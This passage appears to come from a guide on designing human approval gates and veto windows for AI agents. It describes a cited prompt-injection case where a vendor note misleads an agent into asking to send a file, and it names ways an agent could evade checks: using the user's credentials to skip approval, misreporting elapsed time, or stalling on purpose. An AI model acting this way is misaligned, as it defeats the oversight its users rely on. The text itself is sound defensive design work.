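The finding weakens the case for a common way of reducing prompts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that designers consider removing the approval step for types of action that users always approve. If most people approve even a clearly dangerous command, a long record of approvals is poor evidence that an action is safe.

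Reviewers may lose attention over repeated approvals, which is a reason to use few gates and time them carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and the maintenance plan is such a change. A designer can add breaks between reviews with an ordinary constraint, such as requiring at least 20 minutes between one answer and the next request. With the minimum break, two reviews of up to 30 minutes each take up to 80 minutes, which the check will include. A team would have to test whether such breaks restore a reviewer's attention, for example by inserting faults and seeing whether the reviewer catches them.

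Reviewers need the right information as much as they need attention. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note mislead the agent, which later asks for permission to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The request looks like what the user wanted, and the reviewer can't tell whether the file is safe to send without knowing what the agent did earlier. A prompt that displays only the pending action omits that history, while a complete log includes it but requires her to find the relevant steps herself.

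The paper proposes a summary that compares the action's combined effect with the user's original instructions, but warns that such summaries bring their own risks. A review time in the timing network is therefore valid only for the display used to measure it. If the team measured 30 minutes with a good summary and then replaced the summary with a raw log, the plan would still pass the check, but the reviewer would no longer have enough time.

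### Keeping the agent to the plan

Passing the check does not force an agent to follow its plan. Even if the plan's timing network is correct, ordinary software errors can keep a person's decision from taking effect. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents acted after an approval and stopped after a rejection. Seven of 300 paired approvals led to unfinished work. Four public workflows built with n8n, a tool for automating business tasks, carried out the protected action after the person had clicked "Reject".

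Whatever enforces the plan must be outside the agent. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, only a separate commit program holds the password or key for the irreversible action. An agent that misbehaves can still prevent a commit, but it can't make one without a valid approval. Many programming agents don't meet this condition because the commands they run can access the user's own credentials, so they could skip the approval step and make the change directly.

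*Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* compares four places to put the enforcement:

- **A gateway on the network** sees the agent's requests to its tools, and is hard to bypass if all traffic has to pass through it.
- **Code inside the agent's software** has the most information about what the agent is doing, but a bug or an unmonitored tool can get around it.
- **The operating system's core** is the hardest to bypass. It sees only low-level events, such as an open connection, and can't tell a harmless database query from a change to the tables.
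- **A hook in the vendor's service** is the main option for agents that run on someone else's computers. The customer has to trust the vendor to call it before every action.

For a veto window, the enforcement program also needs its own clock and record of when the notice went out. If the agent reports these times, a mistaken or manipulated agent can claim that 35 minutes have passed when only five have. The program should start the window when it sends the notice, hold the credential until the window ends, and refuse the commit if anyone has cancelled. For an approval gate, it should also check that the answer was yes and that the approval hasn't expired.

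The same program can send the request by minute 45 if the agent has finished preparing but hasn't asked. It can't finish the preparation itself, so an agent that works too slowly, or stalls on purpose, can still make the company miss the slot.
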